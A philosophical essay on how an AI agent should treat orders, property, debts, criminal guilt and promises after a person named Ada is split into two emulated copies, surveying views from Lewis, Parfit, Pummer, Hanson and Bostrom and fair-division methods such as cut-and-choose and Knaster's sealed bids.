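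The stage view and branching persons give "me" a definite reference, but this does not help the agent choose an owner, because "I will have my house" is true whether A or B has it. On Mills's view, the same words express two orders, to keep the house for A and to keep it for B, and the agent can carry out both only if the copies share the house.

However, the order is clearer about whether to sell. If the agent sells the house to a stranger, neither copy has it, so the order is not carried out on any of these readings. B can therefore cite the order against A's demand for a sale, even though it does not establish that the house should go to B. A could answer that A also gave the order and has now withdrawn it. A theory of reference does not settle whether one copy can cancel a shared order, because that is a question about authority.

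The order "Give the house to whoever wakes in the left room" has the same definite meaning on every theory, even though Ada could not have used "I" to single out A. Before the split, "I" gets its reference from the stage that is speaking, and A and B share everything about that stage. A description can single out one of them by a difference that arises later. Parfit makes a similar point about Lewis's theory when he says that, before the split, one could pick out one of the two people as "the next winner of the State Lottery". Moyer's example is the person who will be first to leave the duplication centre.

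This is compatible with Lewis's claim about shared thoughts. A and B both have the thought that the person in the left room should get the house, and it is about the same person whichever of them thinks it. But S cannot have a purely selfish desire for A to get the house.

A description can still fit more than one person. This one fits two people if the laboratory puts both machines in the left room, and it also fits a technician who falls asleep there overnight. But these are drafting errors that Ada could have prevented by describing the machine more carefully.

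On all three theories, the order **"Obey only me"** is a useful defence against outsiders. A thief who has learned Ada's passphrase is neither A nor B and was never Ada, so the thief has no claim to obedience. But the order does not settle which copy the agent should follow. On Lewis's weak reading, the agent must obey at least one of the copies and nobody else, so it may follow either. On the strong reading, it must obey both, which it cannot do while they disagree.

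Sider's and Moyer's views don't single out one copy to obey either. On these views, Ada will be A and she will be B, so an agent that obeys whomever she will be has to listen to both. The word "only" might suggest a single commander, but A and B would fit that reading equally well.

### Orders given after the split

Once A and B have separate stages, the word "me" is no longer ambiguous. If A tells the agent, "Obey only me," then "me" refers to A on Lewis's theory, the stage view and the branching view alike. If B says the same words, "me" refers to B, and the agent cannot follow both orders even though it understands them.

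Under Lewis's theory, A is wrong to say that an old instruction was Ada's and not A's, because A was there and gave it. The theory also implies that both copies bought the house, so neither has to rely on what Parfit called quasi-memory. But these facts hold equally for A and B, so they give neither copy priority.

Only the order about the left room favored one copy over the other, and it would have done so on any of the three theories. Even that order may not end the quarrel, because on Lewis's theory B helped give the house to A before the split and may now want to take it back.

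## Responsibility, promises and debts after the split

A and B both have good reason to claim Ada's house but little reason to accept her debts. A copy who tells the agent "I am Ada" may be tempted to deny it to the police. If a link to Ada gives the copies her powers, they will have to explain why it doesn't also give them her guilt, promises and debts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) traces the explicit link between personal identity and responsibility to John Locke, who called "person" a forensic term, one for assigning actions and their merit. Thomas Reid rejected Locke's theory of identity but still called identity "the foundation of all rights and obligations". Fission makes that principle hard to apply, because Ada cannot be identical with both A and B and may be identical with neither.

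### Could Ada escape guilt by splitting?

Suppose Ada killed someone a week before the scan. If neither A nor B is Ada, and only the person who did something can deserve punishment for it, nobody is left to punish. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan (2023) imagines a society in which people can split whenever they choose. If splitting ends the wrongdoer's existence, a law that punished only wrongdoers would deter hardly anyone there, because people could split before their trials.

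Mark Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, argues that any account of identity that rules out fission has serious problems, especially for criminal punishment. Many accounts rule it out with a "no-branching" condition, under which a person survives only if there is a single successor. Walker's own account allows branching by distinguishing types from tokens. A novel is a type and each printed copy is a token, so two copies are two books in one sense and the same book in another. An earlier article, *Personal Identity and Uploading*, applied the distinction to emulation, arguing that uploading loses the token but saves the type, and that saving the type may be worth losing the token. On this approach, A and B are different tokens but the same person by type, so a court can hold each of them responsible for what Ada did.

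But matching minds cannot be enough for guilt. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, describes a woman who spent an evening watching a sunset. A machine then alters her mind so that she seems to remember committing a murder that someone else committed. Her mind now matches the murderer's, but her memories have the wrong cause, and Pummer finds it hard to believe that she deserves any punishment. A type account therefore needs something like the causal condition in Parfit's Relation R.

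It also needs to keep A from inheriting the guilt for what B does after the split. Pummer considers someone who, before dividing, intends one successor to rob a bank and the other to give money to charity. The charitable successor might deserve punishment for having intended the robbery, but the robbery would only be evidence of that intention.

Walker rejects Lewis's theory of overlapping persons, although that theory also makes both copies answerable. On Lewis's theory, A and B shared Ada's body before the split, so both committed the murder, and a court could punish both while still punishing only people who committed the crime. But the theory also has the odd consequence that a court trying Ada before the scan would not know how many culprits were on trial.

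*Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* gives another example of this odd counting. Six people are about to share a pie when one announces that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. If she is already a hundred people, and the group wants the greatest total happiness, she should get the whole pie, because the other five lose 160 units of enjoyment between them while each of the hundred gains 31. Someone could avoid this result by counting person-stages instead of persons, but would then have to explain why two murderers count as one.

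One could reach Walker's verdict on punishment without a new theory of identity by keeping the no-branching condition and giving up the rule that only the same person can deserve punishment. Pummer takes this approach. If B's machine had failed to start, A would have been Ada and would have deserved punishment, and it is hard to believe that A escapes punishment because of a technicality in the logic of identity. Jeff Sebo's *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) goes further and models responsibility for one's own past on responsibility between different people. Someone can be complicit in a past act, or liable for it, without being the agent who did it.

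### Does splitting double the punishment?

If both copies are answerable, a court still has to decide how much punishment each deserves. Suppose Ada deserved twenty years in prison. She has since repented, and punishing her would not deter anyone or make anyone safer. Pummer uses a case like this to show that three plausible claims conflict:

- **Desert:** people who culpably do serious wrong deserve punishment for that reason alone, even if it benefits nobody.
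- **Irrelevance of others:** the mere existence of another person cannot change how much punishment someone deserves.
- **Irrelevance of division:** splitting cannot by itself increase the total punishment deserved.

If only A had woken up, A would have deserved twenty years. B's existence cannot change that, so A still deserves twenty years. By the same reasoning, B also deserves twenty years, which makes forty in total and contradicts the third claim. There are four ways to resolve the contradiction.

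| Answer | Each copy deserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the same person can deserve punishment | Nothing, if neither copy is Ada | Ada escapes by splitting |
| The copies divide the punishment | 10 years | A deserves less because B happened to wake up |
| Each copy deserves all of it | 20 years | The total grows with every split |
| Nobody deserves punishment for its own sake | Nothing on this ground | The belief that Ada deserved punishment in the first place |

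If a murderer's prison sentence were divided among the people who result from splitting, ten rounds would produce 1,024 people who each deserved about a week in prison. Pummer objects that luck can affect how much punishment people suffer but not how much they deserve. Satan, for example, would deserve no less punishment if he found a bunker where nobody could punish him.

If each copy instead received the full punishment, one murder would call for a total of 20,480 years in prison after ten rounds of division, although nobody had done anything else wrong. Pummer thinks someone who believes wrongdoers deserve punishment could perhaps accept this, by arguing that ordinary ideas about fault were never meant for people who divide.

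He finds a harder problem in fusion, where two people merge into one. In his example, Angela deserves twenty years for a planned murder, and Barbara deserves fifteen for an impulsive one. They are otherwise almost exactly alike. A machine matches Barbara's memories to Angela's, and the two then merge into Carol. Punishing Carol is like punishing both women, so her sentence should be a compromise, perhaps 17.5 years. If a million people who each deserved twenty years had merged with Barbara, the compromise should be much closer to twenty.

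Suppose Angela first splits into a million copies, and seconds later they all merge with Barbara to form Dorothy. If every copy deserved the full twenty years, Dorothy should get a longer sentence than Carol. But a few seconds of splitting and merging hardly seem to justify that. Pummer concludes that the puzzle gives some reason to rethink the belief in desert. He adds that someone could perhaps give up this version of the belief and still hold that people can deserve punishment regardless of benefits such as deterrence.

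A and B have no plans to merge, so a court that thinks people should get the punishment they deserve has more reason to give each of them the full sentence than to give each half. But halving can still be a good rule for money.

### A debt of $100,000

Suppose Ada also owed a lender $100,000. If each copy independently owed the full amount, the lender would collect $200,000. Pummer suggests that each of N copies might instead owe 1/N of the debt, or $50,000 each for Ada's two copies. Luck is less of an objection here because debtors can already owe less through luck, as when a lender forgives a debt or a third party takes it on.

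But halving the debt can harm the lender, who never agreed to the split. If A gambles everything away while B prospers, the lender gets only $50,000 from B, although Ada could have paid in full had she not split. A better rule lets the lender collect the whole sum once, from either copy, and lets the copy who pays recover half from the other. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. It shifts the risk of A's gambling from the lender to B, which is hard on B, but B at least inherits from the person who borrowed the money.

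With Ada's savings intact, the agent can avoid the problem by repaying the loan before it divides anything. That leaves $1.1 million, or $550,000 for each copy. The debt is paid from the property, so nobody has to decide who Ada was. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI agents, in which humans would own a company that any collection of AIs could run, and the assets listed in the company's name could be legally seized.

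### Promises and a fiancé

One payment to the lender clears the debt for both copies, and some of Ada's promises work the same way. If she promised to return a neighbour's ladder, for example, either copy can take it back. Both must keep a friend's secret, though, if she promised to, because the secret is out once either of them tells it.

Ada's promise to marry Marcus is harder to deal with. *Love and Fission* (Blumson and Joaquin 2024) discusses a similar case from the television series *Living with Yourself*. Miles pays for a therapy that secretly replaces clients with improved clones. His original body survives by accident, and two men with his memories come home to his wife, Kate. Constancy requires her to go on loving Miles, but exclusivity requires her to love only one person.

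What Kate owes the two men depends partly on which theory of identity is right. If a person who splits in two dies, her promise of lifelong love ends with the split. If the best candidate inherits the identity, she owes her love to the man in the old body, but when two clones tie, as A and B do, neither inherits it. If Miles survives as both men, or if both were there from the start, constancy requires her to love both, which exclusivity forbids.

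Limiting Kate's vow of constancy and exclusivity to a week wouldn't avoid the conflict, because the split could happen within that week. Blumson and Joaquin conclude that if fission is possible, constancy and exclusivity cannot both be obligatory unless people can face real moral dilemmas, in which whatever they do is wrong. They are more willing to give up exclusivity.

Blumson and Joaquin write about love, but a mutual promise to marry raises the same conflict. If Ada's claim on Marcus passes to both copies, he owes marriage to two people but in most countries can legally marry only one. He may also reasonably reply that he proposed to one woman and never agreed to choose between two. All three must negotiate new terms. A can release Marcus from his promise to her, but not from his promise to B, so an agent that cancelled the wedding on A's order would be giving up a claim that also belonged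 to B.

### What can Ada want for herself?

Ada could avoid much of this trouble by leaving directions before the scan. It seems natural to let her wishes decide the shares, since the property is hers and both copies will continue her life. But she would usually make such decisions out of self-interest, and Jacob Ross argues that everyday thinking about self-interest fails in cases of fission, even on theories on which nobody dies in the split.

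As Noonan presents the argument, a man called Clive has known nothing but torture. He can choose an operation that leaves one successor, who will be tortured for ten more years, or a fission that leaves two, one of whom will be tortured for ten more years and the other for nine. Clive has no good reason to prefer fission, because it adds a second miserable life without shortening the first.

Ross then adds a coin toss to both options. In the operation with one successor, the coin decides which half of Clive's brain survives, and whoever wakes up suffers for ten years. In the fission, the coin decides which successor suffers for ten years and which for nine. If Clive will be one of the two successors, he seems to have an even chance of suffering for ten years or nine, an average of 9.5. Someone who cares about their own future for its own sake would therefore have a reason to choose fission,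 although it still produces two tortured lives instead of one.

Noonan defends the overlapping-persons view by replying that if Clive chooses fission, two people share his body before the split, and neither can single himself out in thought as "I". They can think only that one of *us* will suffer for ten years and the other for nine, which is certain however the coin lands. Since neither can ask, "Will I be the one who gets nine?", neither expects 9.5 years.

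After the split, the luckier successor can think, "I would have suffered for ten years if we had not split." Ross finds it counterintuitive that this person has a selfish reason to prefer the split, when all it did was add nine years of torture to the world. Noonan sees nothing wrong with that. An impartial God might ignore the difference, but nine years of torture is better than ten for the person concerned.

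The reply is consistent, but it depends on Lewis's claim that people who share a stage cannot have separate selfish desires. Sider's example of the man in a coma is therefore a problem for Noonan too. Perhaps each of the two people in Clive's body already has an interest in getting nine years, even though neither can express it yet.

The disagreement affects whether Ada can treat unequal shares as a gamble. Suppose she leaves $900,000 to one copy and $300,000 to the other, and a coin toss decides which copy gets which share. On Ross's reasoning, if she survives the split, her expected share is $600,000. On Noonan's, she knows that one of "us" will have $900,000 and the other $300,000, and there is no further question about which one she will be. The poorer copy can complain about the arrangement afterwards, but could not have objected separately before the split.

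### Are two successors better than one?

A tempting way to value a split is to treat it as an even lottery between becoming A and becoming B. Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022), in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*, call this the prudential average view. It implies that two equally good successors are no better for Ada than one. They argue against it by comparing three outcomes, in which each year of life is equally good:

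- **Single success:** A lives for 40 years and B never wakes up.
- **One-and-a-half success:** A lives for 40 years and B for 20.
- **Double success:** A and B each live for 40 years.

If B alone had survived for 20 years, that would have been better for Ada than death. A's survival should not cancel that good, because Ada's relation to each copy contains what matters whether or not the other exists. One-and-a-half success is therefore at least as good for her as single success. Double success is better than both, since it adds 20 good years to B's life and takes nothing from A. The average view is wrong about one-and-a-half success because the average is 30 years, which places that outcome below single success.

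If Ada adds up the value of her successors' lives, uploading and then being copied a huge number of times would be extraordinarily good for her. The argument does not require her to add them up, and Gustafsson and Kosonen allow that a few excellent lives might be worth more to her than any number of mediocre ones.

Neither Gustafsson and Kosonen nor Noonan discusses how to divide an estate. If each extra dollar does a copy less good than the last, and A and B have the same needs, equal shares are best whether Ada averages their well-being or adds it up. The choice of method does matter when she decides how many copies to make. Her savings would give two copies $600,000 each or twelve copies $100,000 each. Two copies would have the higher average well-being, but twelve might have the higher total. The claim that more successors are better assumes that other things are equal, which they are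 not when each new copy leaves less money for the others.

Lewis's weak plural desire, that at least one of us should survive, would be satisfied if Ada left everything to A while B lived in poverty. The argument for two good successors gives her a reason to want more. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that the copies' relations to each other do not contain what matters in survival, so A and B can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. For example, if both hire lawyers to fight over the savings, each may be acting sensibly while the fees use up the money. Ada cares about both copies, so she has a reason to prevent this by fixing their shares before the scan.

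### Does equal authority bring equal liability?

Ada can decide what the copies owe each other, but not what they owe anyone else. If she could leave the savings to B and the debt to A, she could cheat any lender by splitting. She also could not name one copy to go to prison for both.

The copies should share Ada's debts in the same proportion as her property. A copy who takes half the savings as Ada's successor can't fairly deny being her successor when the lender asks for repayment. If A gets three quarters of the savings, A should bear three quarters of the debt. The agent can achieve this by repaying the loan before dividing the savings.

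Guilt is different because it doesn't come from inheriting anything valuable, so B could not avoid a prison sentence by giving up the house. Even if Ada had given A sole command of the agent and left B nothing, B would be as guilty of the murder as A, assuming guilt passes to her successors at all.

For contracts signed after the split, it also matters who could have prevented them. If either copy can sign for both, B may have to pay for a bad bargain that B never saw. In a clan, Hanson's term for all emulations descended from one human, any member could create that risk for the others. It would be fairer to let A's signature bind only A's share unless B has agreed. The agent would then have to record which copy gave each order, which it never needed to do for Ada.

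## Giving all authority to the original

If only one copy could give orders, Ada's agent would not have to record which copy gave each one. A seniority rule leaves all of a person's authority with the original, the copy in the older body or hardware. Any other copy starts a new life under a new name. Suppose the scan had spared Ada's body, so that A woke up in it and B woke up on a machine. A could then sell the house, and B would have no more say than a neighbour.

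### Deciding who is the original

The obvious way to identify the original is by the surviving body. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, suggests that the copy with "complete spatial continuity" could be the one who stays married, though it also considers treating all the copies as equally married. *Copy Rights* (Sandberg, 2001) imagines the laws of a fictional world in which some jurisdictions give the "prime individual" more rights than the copies.

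Hardware is a worse guide to who the original is, because Hanson expects emulations to change bodies and brains fairly often. Suppose an emulated Ada moves to a new computer at noon, and at one o'clock a technician loads a copy of her into her old one. Judging by hardware, the copy would be the original, although everyone has spent the past hour treating the woman in the new computer as Ada.

A public register could avoid this problem by recording who holds Ada's legal identity and leaving the entry with the first holder until that person dies or gives it up. It would need a rule for people whose first body is dead. In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, Martine Rothblatt (2012) suggests that the state could issue a new birth certificate, or cancel the death certificate on the grounds that the person never really died. Rothblatt thinks either method would work as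 well for several versions as for one, because even in an ordinary life a person's single identity contains many versions of them. Rothblatt expects that most versions would want to keep sharing one legal identity. A version who wanted to leave would go to court with evidence from psychologists that they had become a different person.

The choice between the two certificates would matter a lot under a seniority rule. If a court cancelled Ada's death certificate, she would still own her savings, and the register could name an emulation as their holder. If it issued birth certificates instead, A and B would both legally be newcomers, and the savings would presumably go to Ada's heirs.

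Ada could also choose the senior copy by tossing a coin before the scan. If it lands heads, the copy that wakes in the left room keeps all of Ada's authority. Both copies would remember agreeing to the toss.

A legal column in The Escapist, a pop-culture magazine, considers a perfect clone and objects to leaving such important rights to chance. It suggests waiting until the two people have diverged and then testing them on something they both value, such as strength, intellect or wealth. The column concedes that chance may still decide the winner, since the two start out identical, but argues that chance would at least have produced a real difference between them. This seems too small a gain to justify a long delay, during which somebody would still have to control the savings.

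### The lawyer and her copy

Hanson's contract lawyer can accept seniority in advance, knowing that she will keep her job, her spouse and possessions such as a painting. Hanson supposes that she has no feelings either way about having more people like herself around. He thinks she might plausibly agree to the copying if she expected the copy to find life worth living. In symbols, his condition is:

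*w* + *rE* ≥ *m*

Here *w* is the copy's yearly wage, *E* is the wealth she starts with, *r* is the interest rate, and *m* is the lowest yearly income at which she would be glad to exist. *E* can be negative, because the copy might have to borrow money to buy her own brain and body.

Suppose lawyers earn $60,000 a year, *m* is $30,000, and the copy owes $200,000 at 5 percent interest. If she pays only the $10,000 annual interest, she has $50,000 a year to live on and would rather exist than not. She could accept a debt of up to $600,000 on those terms. If the lender wants the $200,000 back in ten equal yearly instalments, each is about $25,900. That leaves her $34,100 a year, slightly above her minimum.

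The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Hanson expects lawyers who accept it to keep copying themselves until wages fall too low for another copy to be worth making. With interest-only loans of $200,000, that happens at a wage of $40,000. Hanson notes that a lender might share more of the risk, as in a joint investment. The table compares the two loans with a contract that gives the lender a quarter of the copy's wage.

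| Yearly wage | Left after ten-year instalments | Left after interest only | Left after giving up a quarter of the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $34,100 | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| $50,000 | $24,100 | $40,000 | $37,500 |
| $40,000 | $14,100 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

A copy who signed up for instalments when wages were high would fall below her minimum at $50,000. Hanson imagines copies who run out of money facing eviction from their brains and bodies. The original also suffers because her wage falls along with everyone else's, though seniority lets her keep the painting.

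A copy's preference for existing over not existing is a low standard for judging the deal. At $34,100 a year, she is better off than if nobody had made her, but much worse off than a woman with the same skills and memories who owes nothing. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001) holds that people who create new beings have a duty to make fair provision for them. Starting a copy in debt might be compatible with that duty if she could comfortably repay the loan, but not if her maker had good reason to expect wages to collapse.

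The copy's consent doesn't settle the matter either. Bostrom and Shulman warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted such workers. Hanson's model shows how this could happen, because a lawyer with an *m* of $15,000 would keep making copies long after the others had stopped. Bostrom and Shulman add that we should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if they would approve of being created.

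The lawyer may also agree too easily if she assumes she will wake up as the original. It would be better to ask whether she would sign if she had to be willing to wake up as either the original or the copy, because both will remember signing and one of them will be in debt.

### The advantages of a single holder

The case for seniority is mostly practical. The Escapist calls giving everything to one person clean and easy and points out that it requires no new legal categories. Ada's bank can keep her account open under the same name, her lender knows whom to bill, and her fiancé Marcus is still engaged to one person.

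Economists have a more general argument for putting one person in charge. Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, explain that a single owner gets the full benefit of any improvement, bears the full cost of any mistake, and doesn't have to bargain with co-owners. If A alone owns the house, A can compare the sale price with the pleasure of living there and decide. But the argument doesn't identify which copy should be the owner, because it applies equally well to B.

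Seniority also removes some bad reasons for making copies. Someone who makes two hundred copies just before an election still has one vote, provided the copies get none. A thief who steals Ada's scan and runs it creates a new person, but that person has no claim on her house. If every copy were entitled to an equal share, Ada could lose half her property if the thief ran a single copy.

But the rule does not stop people from getting rich by copying themselves. Hanson mentions that the original could be the one who lends the copy money. Suppose the lawyer lends her copy the $200,000 and demands $25,000 a year for as long as the copy lives. When wages are $60,000, the copy keeps $35,000 and still prefers to exist, while the lawyer collects $15,000 a year more than she would from ordinary interest. Ten copies would bring her an extra $150,000 a year. A seniority rule therefore needs a limit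 on what copies can owe their makers.

None of these writers discusses an agent like Ada's, but such an agent could easily follow the rule once it knew which copy was which. Since both copies know the same passwords, the agent would have to tell them apart by something the scan did not copy, such as A's fingerprint or a physical key that stayed with A.

### When there is no original, or the copy gets nothing

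In Ada's actual case, neither copy has an older body, older hardware or an earlier place in a register. If the agent relied on a smaller difference, such as which machine has the lower serial number, a bribed technician could decide who got the house, because the laboratory's staff control details like that.

In *Ideas wanted*, a discussion of democracy among emulations on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter says that there is no difference between "copy" and "original" for emulations, and that before the split an emulation has no reason to care about one more than the other. If Ada had chosen a winner by lot in advance, the agent could follow her choice. She left no directions, so a lottery held now would take all authority from one copy based on a draw that neither had agreed to.

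The unfairness remains even when it is clear who the original is. Suppose again that A has Ada's body and B wakes up on a machine. B remembers the years of work that paid for the house, but now has no house, savings or job. One reply is that A did the work and B appeared only afterwards, but The Escapist rejects this because the clone has all the original's memories and experiences.

Memories alone don't earn someone a house, just as they didn't make Pummer's sunset watcher guilty of murder. But her memories had the wrong cause, whereas B's come from work that Ada really did. On Lewis's theory, B also did that work, because A and B shared Ada's body at the time.

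How unfair seniority is to B therefore depends on whether the body matters. Someone who agrees with Bernard Williams that a person must keep the same body will say that A is Ada and has never stopped owning the house. B's disappointment is then like that of someone who mistakenly believed they had an inheritance. Someone who agrees with Parfit will see A's body as a convenient tie-breaker and will want a better reason for giving B nothing.

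B also has to live somewhere. Sandberg imagines laws that protect copies from deletion but might not let them own property. Without property, B could not pay for the computer that runs B, so B's right to life would be worth little unless someone else had to pay. The Escapist suggests that the government could give the losing clone new identity papers and a relocation package.

In a reply to Hanson, Econlib (2016) predicts that most emulations would be "effectively slaves", partly because humans would at first choose which brains to copy and control the circumstances in which the copies woke up. JURIST (2021) similarly uses the television series *Upload* to warn that current copyright and contract law could turn uploaded people into servants without anyone intending it. If A kept the scan file and the machine along with the house, A would control whether B could go on living. So even a strict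 seniority rule should cover only Ada's outside affairs and leave B in charge of B's own mind.

### Equal moral status and unequal rights

Bostrom and Shulman's principle of ontogeny non-discrimination seems at first to rule out seniority altogether. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, and the principle holds that a being's origin makes no difference to that status. If two beings function alike and have the same experiences, they count equally, even if one was born and the other was built. On this principle, B matters as much as A.

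Bostrom and Shulman mention, as a possible complication, that some philosophers let relationships affect moral status. A would keep Ada's family and friends, but this does not favour A in the view they describe, which is Mary Ann Warren's. In that view, certain psychological capacities are sufficient for moral status, and relationships raise the status of beings whose capacities would otherwise give them less, such as pets and babies. B has all of Ada's capacities, so B has moral status without those relationships.

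Bostrom and Shulman point out that equal moral status doesn't require equal treatment in every respect. A younger sister matters as much as an older one, but she doesn't own half of what her sister bought before she was born. A seniority rule is compatible with the principle if it only determines who keeps Ada's old property, and B still has the same basic protections as anyone else. It violates the principle if it lets A delete B or ignore B's suffering because B is "only a copy". The comparison with sisters is limited because B, unlike the younger sister, remembers buying the property.

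Bostrom and Shulman also allow that there may be overriding practical reasons for the law to treat beings of equal status differently. For example, the law might limit the political power of copies produced by illegal mass copying, both to discourage the practice and to reduce its effects when it happens.

This exception would not justify leaving B with nothing, because it concerns political power and B is one person whom a laboratory made legally. Even for illegal copies, it matters who did the copying. If a politician copies herself a thousand times, each copy remembers deciding to break the law. If a pirate steals her scan and makes the copies, the copies are victims of the crime, and losing the vote harms them further. There may still be a good reason to limit their votes, but it cannot be that they deserve it.

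### Giving the maker's rights to the copy

One commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposes the reverse of seniority for illegal copying. Anyone who makes an illegal clone would lose their property, rights and titles to the clone. The commenter wants to stop clones from cooperating in their own enslavement. Clones have a strong reason to hide if the law would punish or delete them, but under this rule they would gain by going to the police.

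The rule would work best against people who copy someone else. Suppose a thief with $1 million runs a stolen scan of Ada. The thief would lose the money to her. She would not want to give it back, and she would have something to live on.

The rule is a much weaker deterrent to people who copy themselves. Someone who cares about Relation R and not the body loses little of what matters to her when her property passes to a person who continues her life. If Ada were dying, she might even break the law so that a healthy emulation could take over her house. The rule would also reward the clone, who remembers planning the crime and so is as much to blame as the original.

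Another commenter asks what would happen if someone made a hundred clones, since a hundredth of a person's property and social support might be too little to live on. Ada's savings and house are worth $1.8 million together, so each clone would get $18,000. The proposer also admits that the rule doesn't help when someone designs a servile mind. An obedient clone could inherit everything and then immediately give it back.

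### People and their AI twins

A present-day proposal about AI twins resembles the seniority rule. Jurcys and colleagues define these twins as digital representations of particular people, built from their personal data, that simulate their knowledge, behaviour and interactions. One example is DigiDan, a language model trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Companies that run digital platforms now generally control what people create there. Jurcys and colleagues argue that people should own their twins, because a twin gets its value from the data of the person it represents.

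They apply three traditional tests for property:

- **Clear boundaries:** the data that makes up the twin has definite limits.
- **Exclusive control:** the person can keep others out, and the company that hosts the twin cannot cut the person off from it.
- **Value:** the twin is worth something to the person.

For the ownership to be real, they add, people must also be able to move their twins from one platform to another.

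The human then has all the authority and the twin has none, as with an original and a copy. This is easier to accept than seniority over B because, if the twin is not a person, nobody loses anything. Suppose Ada had a twin that answered her messages in her style, and the twin told her agent to keep the house while Ada told the agent to sell. The agent should obey Ada. The twin did not earn the savings and has no life of its own for the sale to disrupt, and Ada could delete it without wronging it.

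Jurcys and colleagues arrange twins on a spectrum. Imitation copies a voice or a face, and simulation models how someone would probably reason. Emulation, in their sense, means a twin that acts for a person, for example by managing tasks, which is different from the brain emulation that produced A and B. Replication, at the far end, aims to continue a person's identity, values and lived experience. They stress that moral and legal judgements have to change as a twin moves along the spectrum.

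Their three tests would not detect that change. Ada's brain scan is a file with exact boundaries, she could have held the only key to it, and it would have been extremely valuable to her. It would pass every test, yet running it produces someone whom nobody should own. Excluding B requires a different reason, and Jurcys and colleagues mention one in passing when they give slaves as an example of something that should not count as property.

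A twin's convincing answers are weak evidence that it has become a person. In one experiment that Jurcys and colleagues describe, researchers built twins of 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced the people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own. A system could imitate people this well without being someone who can be harmed.

Control could also rest on something other than property. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* draws on Parfit to ask whether a replica could be an extension of someone's personhood without being identical to them, and whether this would give the original person privileged rights over the replica's creation and the data needed to make it. Such rights would suit a twin that is not a person. But if the replica became a person who continued Ada's mental life, it could appeal to the same relationship to claim a say over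 her data too.

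## Dividing property and areas of control

A seniority rule would give B none of Ada's savings, even though B remembers earning them. Sandberg (1997), in the mailing-list post *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, suggested a more generous default, under which the copies would divide the original person's possessions "equitably". The person could arrange something more complicated beforehand, much as people write wills, and the copies could choose to pool their resources in a collective.

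An "equitable" division can be unequal. If A had Ada's body and B ran on a rented computer, one of them might need much more to live on. But A and B woke up with the same needs on matching machines, so it is hard to justify anything except giving each a claim to half of Ada's $1.8 million.

Copying technology does not itself require this or any other division. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026) reports a simulation in which sixteen software agents and sixteen copies of their route-planning skill worked through 64 paid tasks under three sets of rules. In one, each copy was a new business that kept its own earnings. In another, the copies belonged to the original owners, who collected the pay while temporary workers with no accounts did the tasks. In the third, each copy was a successor that took on the original's standing commitments but not its money. Planning and timing were identical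 in all three runs, and only ownership, duties and payments differed.

B would have good reason to object to being a successor with a share of Ada's obligations but none of her savings. Gurney's simulation does not show how badly this could go, because every original started with an empty account and no task failed.

### What there is to divide

The copies can easily split the savings, with $600,000 going to each. The house is harder to divide because half a house is little use to anyone. They could sell it and share the money, but then A would get everything A asked for on the first morning, and B would get nothing B asked for.

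Ada's knowledge and files hardly need dividing, since A and B both remember what she knew and the agent can duplicate her photographs for almost nothing. But some knowledge is valuable only while few people have it. If Ada had invented a manufacturing process, B could sell the secret and leave A with something worthless. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances might share rights in their intellectual property or reputation, and that the law may need to restrict an instance's freedom to sell valuable intellectual property it embodies. A similar rule for A and B would let both use the invention but require them to share the proceeds if either sold it.

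Ada can't divide her job on her own, because her employer agreed to hire one person. Sandberg thought that copies would have to renegotiate social contracts such as marriage, and the same seems true of employment. The employer might take both copies, let them work half the week each, or choose one. One-off work is simpler. In Gurney's successor arrangement, a task that binds the whole line of copies creates a single duty, so whichever copy does the work gets the fee and the others no longer owe anything. If Ada had promised to translate a book, A could translate it and keep the payment, and B would no longer have to do it.

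### Cutting and choosing

Suppose the agent has left the estate untouched for a year. A has grown fond of the house and now values it at $700,000. B now wants to leave and expects a sale to bring only $500,000 after repairs, fees and taxes.

They could use a very old method in which one person divides the goods into two lots and the other chooses one. If the divider makes two lots they value equally, they can be sure of getting half the value as they judge it. The chooser gets at least half by taking the lot they prefer.

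If A cuts, A might offer a choice between the house with $250,000 and $950,000 in cash, which A values equally. B takes the cash, which is $100,000 more than half of what B thinks the estate is worth. If B cuts instead, the lots are the house with $350,000 and $850,000 in cash. A takes the house and the $350,000, which together are worth $100,000 more than half of what A thinks the estate is worth. So when the cutter avoids risk by offering two lots they value equally, the chooser gets the whole benefit of A and B's different tastes.

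A cutter who knows the chooser well can take nearly all of that benefit. A could offer B a choice of the house plus $349,000 or $851,000 in cash. B values the first lot at $849,000 and takes the cash, which leaves A $99,000 above half. A and B were one person a year ago, so they know each other's tastes better than ordinary heirs do and would probably argue about who gets to cut.

### Sealed bids

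The Polish mathematician Bronisław Knaster worked out a method during the Second World War that gives everyone the same role. As MacTutor's *Knaster* explains, all the heirs secretly write down what an item is worth to them. The highest bidder gets it and compensates the others through a temporary bank. For Ada's house, it works like this:

1. A bids $700,000 and B bids $500,000, so A gets the house.
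2. A is entitled to half of what A thinks the house is worth, which is $350,000. A pays the other $350,000 into the bank.
3. B is entitled to half of what B thinks it is worth, so B takes out $250,000.
4. The bank still holds $100,000, and each copy takes $50,000.

Overall, A has paid B $300,000. Each of them has $600,000 from the savings, so A ends with the house and $300,000, and B ends with $900,000. A thinks the estate is worth $1.9 million and has received $1 million of it. B thinks it is worth $1.7 million and has received $900,000. By their own valuations, each has received $50,000 more than half the estate.

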